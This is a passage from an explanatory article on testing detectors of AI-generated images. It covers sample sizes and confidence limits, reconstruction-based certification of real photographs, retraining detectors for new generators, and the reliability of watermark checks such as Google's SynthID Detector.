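The tester has to choose the sample size and the number of misses allowed in advance. A tester who sees one miss in 29 images and then extends the test to 46, passing the detector if there are no more misses, gives it a second chance to pass. With two chances, a detector with a true rate of 90% would pass about 7% of the time instead of 5%.

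Very small tests also reject good detectors. A detector that catches 95% of images has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. With 300 images and up to 21 misses allowed, the tester can make the same 90% claim, and this detector would pass about 95% of the time.

The false alarm rate needs a separate test on real photographs. Its limit usually has to be stricter, because most uploads to a typical platform are real. If the detector flags none of 299 photographs, its false alarm rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 photographs with none flagged. For the claims about generated images and real photographs to hold together with 95% confidence, each must be tested at 97.5% confidence, which raises the 29 generated images to 36 and the 299 photographs to 368.

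Yang and Wang (2026), in *SafeRestore*, use the same construction in industrial inspection, where software decides whether to show an inspector a digitally restored image. They set separate limits on two kinds of error and test one fixed policy on images reserved for the test. Their main policy passed in only one of five training runs, and they warn that the certificate doesn't cover choosing a run because it passed. On defect types held out of the main data, one error rate that was supposed to stay below 15% reached 81 to 90%. A detector certified on one generator could fail just as badly on the next.

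### What the test still assumes

The binomial calculation treats the test images as random draws from the source the claim covers. Three hundred landscapes would be a poor test for faked news photographs, so the tester should draw prompts at random from a collection that resembles actual use. People also tend to generate several pictures and post the most convincing one, which may be harder to detect than an average output.

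The generator's settings, adapters and version also matter. In *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Epstein, Jain and colleagues (2023) dated their Midjourney images by when they collected them, because the company might have changed the model behind the same interface.

Images usually change further before a platform receives them. In *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called SAFE. It was 93.4% accurate on PNG images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 83.6% accurate on PNG images from Stable Diffusion 3, but only 49.9% accurate on JPEG images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to compression, although the JPEG images also came from a different collection.

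A tester can measure how processing affects detection by compressing, resizing and reposting copies of the test images. Suppose the claim is that the detector catches at least 95% of images under each of five kinds of processing, with 95% confidence in all five results together. Each result then needs 99% confidence, which requires the detector to catch all of 90 test images. The tester can use the same 90 images for all five kinds of processing.

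A detector that gives one answer for the whole image can't be tested on partly generated images until someone decides whether, for example, a photograph with a replaced sky counts as generated. Epstein and colleagues made photographs in which a generator had filled in one region, and trained a detector to mark the generated pixels.

Finally, a false alarm rate applies only to the source of photographs it was measured on. A limit measured on stock images doesn't cover phone snapshots, especially if the phones apply heavy processing. These conditions narrow the claim, but a tester can vary each one and measure the effect, which is impossible with a generator that doesn't exist yet.

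### Certifying photographs as hard to reproduce

Hashmi and colleagues, whose comparison of twenty detectors found none that was accurate on every generator, propose certifying real photographs instead of trying to label every image. Their method uses the difference in how faithfully a generator reproduces real and generated images. It checks an image in four steps:

1. Caption the image, then use the caption to run a known generator backwards from the image to noise and forwards again, which produces a reconstruction.
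2. Compare the reconstruction with the original in pixels, structure, appearance and CLIP features. Combine these into a score between 0 and 1, which is low when the reconstruction is faithful.
3. Repeat this for every generator in a chosen set.
4. Certify the image as authentic if each score is at or above that generator's threshold. Otherwise abstain, and return a reconstruction that was too faithful.

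To calibrate the thresholds, the tester scores images that each generator is known to have made and sets that generator's threshold so that at most 1% of them reach it. The published thresholds are 0.0365 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.035 for FLUX.1. A photograph that scores 0.041 with Stable Diffusion 3 but 0.034 with FLUX.1 gets no certificate, because FLUX.1 reproduced it too well. The photograph may still be real, but someone with FLUX.1 could have made a very similar picture.

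The 1% limit holds for any mixture of generators in the set. For example, an image made by FLUX.1 has to reach FLUX.1's own threshold, and at most 1% of FLUX.1 images do. Requiring images to reach the other generators' thresholds too can only exclude more of them.

The 1% is uncertain because the calibration sample is finite. To support it with 95% confidence, a tester could generate 299 images and place the threshold just above the highest score. The calibration set that Hashmi and colleagues describe has only 200 images from each of five generators, so even a threshold above the highest of 200 scores would support a limit no lower than about 1.5%. Their set also includes no images from FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion 3.5, although they give thresholds for both, so the 1% is less certain for these two. A tester could fix both problems by generating more calibration images.

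The researchers applied 24 ordinary edits, such as cropping, text overlays and heavy compression, to generated images. The reported score stayed below the threshold for every edit except strong noise. But they give one score per edit rather than the share of images that would pass, so these results don't confirm that the 1% limit holds after editing. They also calibrated a stricter threshold against deliberate perturbations. This threshold withstood the attacks they tried but might not withstand others.

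### Why certificates expire

Each certificate lists the generators, their thresholds and the calibration date, because a later generator may be able to reproduce the certified photograph. When a new generator appears, the tester calibrates a threshold for it, rechecks old certificates and revokes those that no longer hold. The existing thresholds stay valid, and nothing has to be retrained.

The method certifies few images, however. For the 3,000 Reddit images, Hashmi and colleagues report a certifiable share of 37.2% with a generator from 2022 and at most 2.63% with generators from 2024. The 37.2% figure is unreliable because it is based on another generator's scores, but the low share with the newer generators is better supported. Only 61 of the images, or 2.0%, reached Stable Diffusion 3's threshold on its own scores, so the method could not certify more than that with any set of generators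 that includes Stable Diffusion 3. Some of the Reddit images were probably generated, so the share among real photographs may be somewhat higher.

The check is also slow, taking 11.67 seconds per image for each generator on one graphics processor. Checking 10,000 uploads against five generators would take almost a week, so the method suits a court or newsroom with a few disputed pictures better than a platform checking its whole feed.

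### Does the 1% limit cover other generators?

The argument for the limit depends on the threshold for the generator that made the image. If that generator isn't in the set, a fake gets a certificate whenever all the known generators fail to reproduce it. This might happen less than 1% of the time if the new generator is closely related to a known one. But the researchers say that photographs are often hard to reproduce because of fine text or complex structure, and a new generator that is much better at these could produce many images that the older ones can't reproduce.

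The experiments don't show how often this would happen. The test images included some from SDXL, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 6. The method didn't use these generators for reconstruction, but the calibration set included images from all three, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a generator used in neither reconstruction nor calibration.

Closed generators are a lasting gap, because running a generator backwards requires its weights. Hashmi and colleagues assume that the most capable generators are public and acknowledge that private ones remain uncovered. A tester who can buy images from a closed generator could still score them with the open generators and raise the thresholds until at most 1% of those images pass, though fewer photographs would then be certified. An ordinary detector is easier to test on closed generators, since it needs only their images.

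### Updating a detector

If a detector fails on a new generator, its developer can train it on images from that generator. In 2023, Epstein and colleagues simulated this with 14 generators released between June 2020 and March 2023, adding them in order of release and retraining the detector on all images so far. Once a generator was in the training data, the detector caught at least 96% of its images, and later updates hardly changed this. Before the update for GLIDE, an early text-to-image model, the detector caught only 15% of GLIDE's images despite a perfect AUC on them, so a better threshold would have been enough.

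Training on everything takes more compute as the collection grows. Continual learning methods update a model with mostly new data and aim to limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of accuracy on earlier tasks. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) lists three approaches: restrict how much the weights can change, add new parts to the model for new tasks, or replay a sample of old images during training. Many systems combine them. *EvoKnow* (2026) describes a method that keeps a shared base fixed and adds a separate component for new evidence, without storing old generated images.

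Wang and colleagues start with a CLIP-based detector and update it whenever its accuracy on a new generator falls below 90%. Each update uses between 100 and 1,000 new images and a replay set of 500 old ones, and penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier generators. The method then averages the old and new weights. At the tenth generator, for example, the old weights make up nine tenths of the average.

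After 13 updates, average accuracy was 92.3%, and accuracy on earlier generators had fallen by an average of 8.9 points since the detector learned them. Without these precautions, updating gave 73.9% and a loss of 23.0 points. Retraining on all the data did better, with 96.0% and a loss of 1.8 points. Most of the decline came from adding Stable Diffusion 2.1, which lowered average accuracy from 96.2% to 87.4%. Its images were the first JPEG files in the sequence, so the detector may have been reacting to the change of format as well as the new generator.

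Forgetting can also be temporary. *DECODE* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) updated a CLIP-based detector for eight generators in turn. With ordinary low-rank fine-tuning, the fourth update reduced average accuracy from 90.4% to 69.5%. After the eighth, accuracy was 96.9%, although the later updates contained no images from the earlier generators. A test after the third or eighth update would not have revealed the drop in between.

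They found two causes. Training on new images changes the features, and it also moves the boundary between "real" and "generated" to suit the latest generator. On images from Google's Imagen 3, AUC stayed high after later updates while accuracy dropped, and resetting the boundary recovered most of the lost accuracy. Their method therefore keeps 50 real and 50 generated images for each generator and refits the final linear layer on all of them after every update. At the end of the sequence, the average loss on the seven earlier generators was 0.39 points, compared with 1.2 to 40.6 points for the ten other methods they tested.

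Such averages can hide a serious failure. A loss of 3 points averaged over seven generators could be a loss of 21 points on one and none on the rest. An update can also change the false alarm rate. The updated detector is statistically a new classifier, so the old certificate doesn't apply to it. The developer has to repeat the test for every generator in the claim and for the real photographs.

The number of test images needed per generator grows slowly as generators are added. For 42 generators, the detector must catch all 132 test images from each, or 5,544 in total, before the developer can claim a detection rate of at least 95% on every generator, with 95% confidence in all the claims together. The developer can reuse old test images if nobody has used them to train, adjust or choose the detector. Otherwise, the developer needs new ones.

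### Watermarks and signed metadata

The maker of an image generator can build it to mark each image it creates, using a watermark or signed metadata. A watermark is a pattern in the pixels that software can detect but people can't see. Signed metadata is a record attached to the file, with a digital signature that reveals tampering. Software that checks for these marks looks for a known signal, so it doesn't have to generalise from old generators to new ones. If a company marks its next model's output in the same way, the existing software can check that model's images from the first day.

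Identifying generated pictures by their marks depends on the cooperation of the generator's maker. Anyone can run an open-weight generator that adds no mark, and Hashmi and colleagues note that users can remove some watermarks by fine-tuning the model. Ordinary processing often strips metadata. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a picture is real.

A detected mark is stronger evidence, but it can also be wrong. In October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public. The tool checks for watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao products. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found five images that the tool classified as made or edited with Google AI, although the politicians who posted them denied it. For one image, a more detailed version of the tool located the watermark in a patch of grass.

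Google updated the tool on 15 October, after which it returned "Unsure" for all five. It later flagged another politician's photograph as made or edited with AI, and she also denied using AI. Full Fact calls the original five likely rather than certain false positives, because it couldn't rule out a small automatic edit such as brightening. Full Fact didn't try to measure how often such errors happen, and it had found the tool useful in almost daily work.

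Google told Full Fact that the threshold has to balance false positives against failing to detect watermarks weakened by later processing. It also said that false positives are more likely when images are checked without prior suspicion. Suppose the false positive rate is 0.1%, and a newsroom checks 100,000 photographs, 100 of which carry a watermark. The tool would find up to 100 real watermarks and wrongly flag about 100 other photographs, so around half of its flags would be wrong.

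A tester could measure the tool's false alarm rate on photographs taken before the watermark existed, which can't contain it unless someone has edited them since. If the tool flagged none of 2,995, the rate on such photographs would be at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. Current phone pictures would need their own test, which would have to exclude any that the phone had edited with AI.

### What an accuracy statement should contain

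A defensible statement about a detector gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and to notice when it no longer applies:

- the detector's version and threshold, and the instruction if it answers in text
- the generator's name, version and adapters, with the dates on which the tester used it
- how the tester chose the prompts and settings, and any processing applied to the images
- the source of the real photographs
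- the rule for labelling partly generated images
- the numbers of images, misses and false alarms, with the limits they support and the confidence level
- what the tester fixed before seeing the results, and how many detectors or versions the tester tried
- the changes that would require a new test

Such a statement could read as follows, with invented numbers: "Version 3.2 of the detector, at a threshold of 0.7, missed 4 of 500 images made with generator X in May from randomly drawn user prompts and then saved as JPEG files. It flagged 3 of 2,000 phone photographs saved in the same way. We fixed the version, threshold and sample sizes beforehand and tested no other version. No image was partly generated. We are 95% confident that the detector both misses at most 2.1% of such images and flags at most 0.5% of such photographs. This claim does not cover updated versions of the detector or generator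 X, or any other generator."
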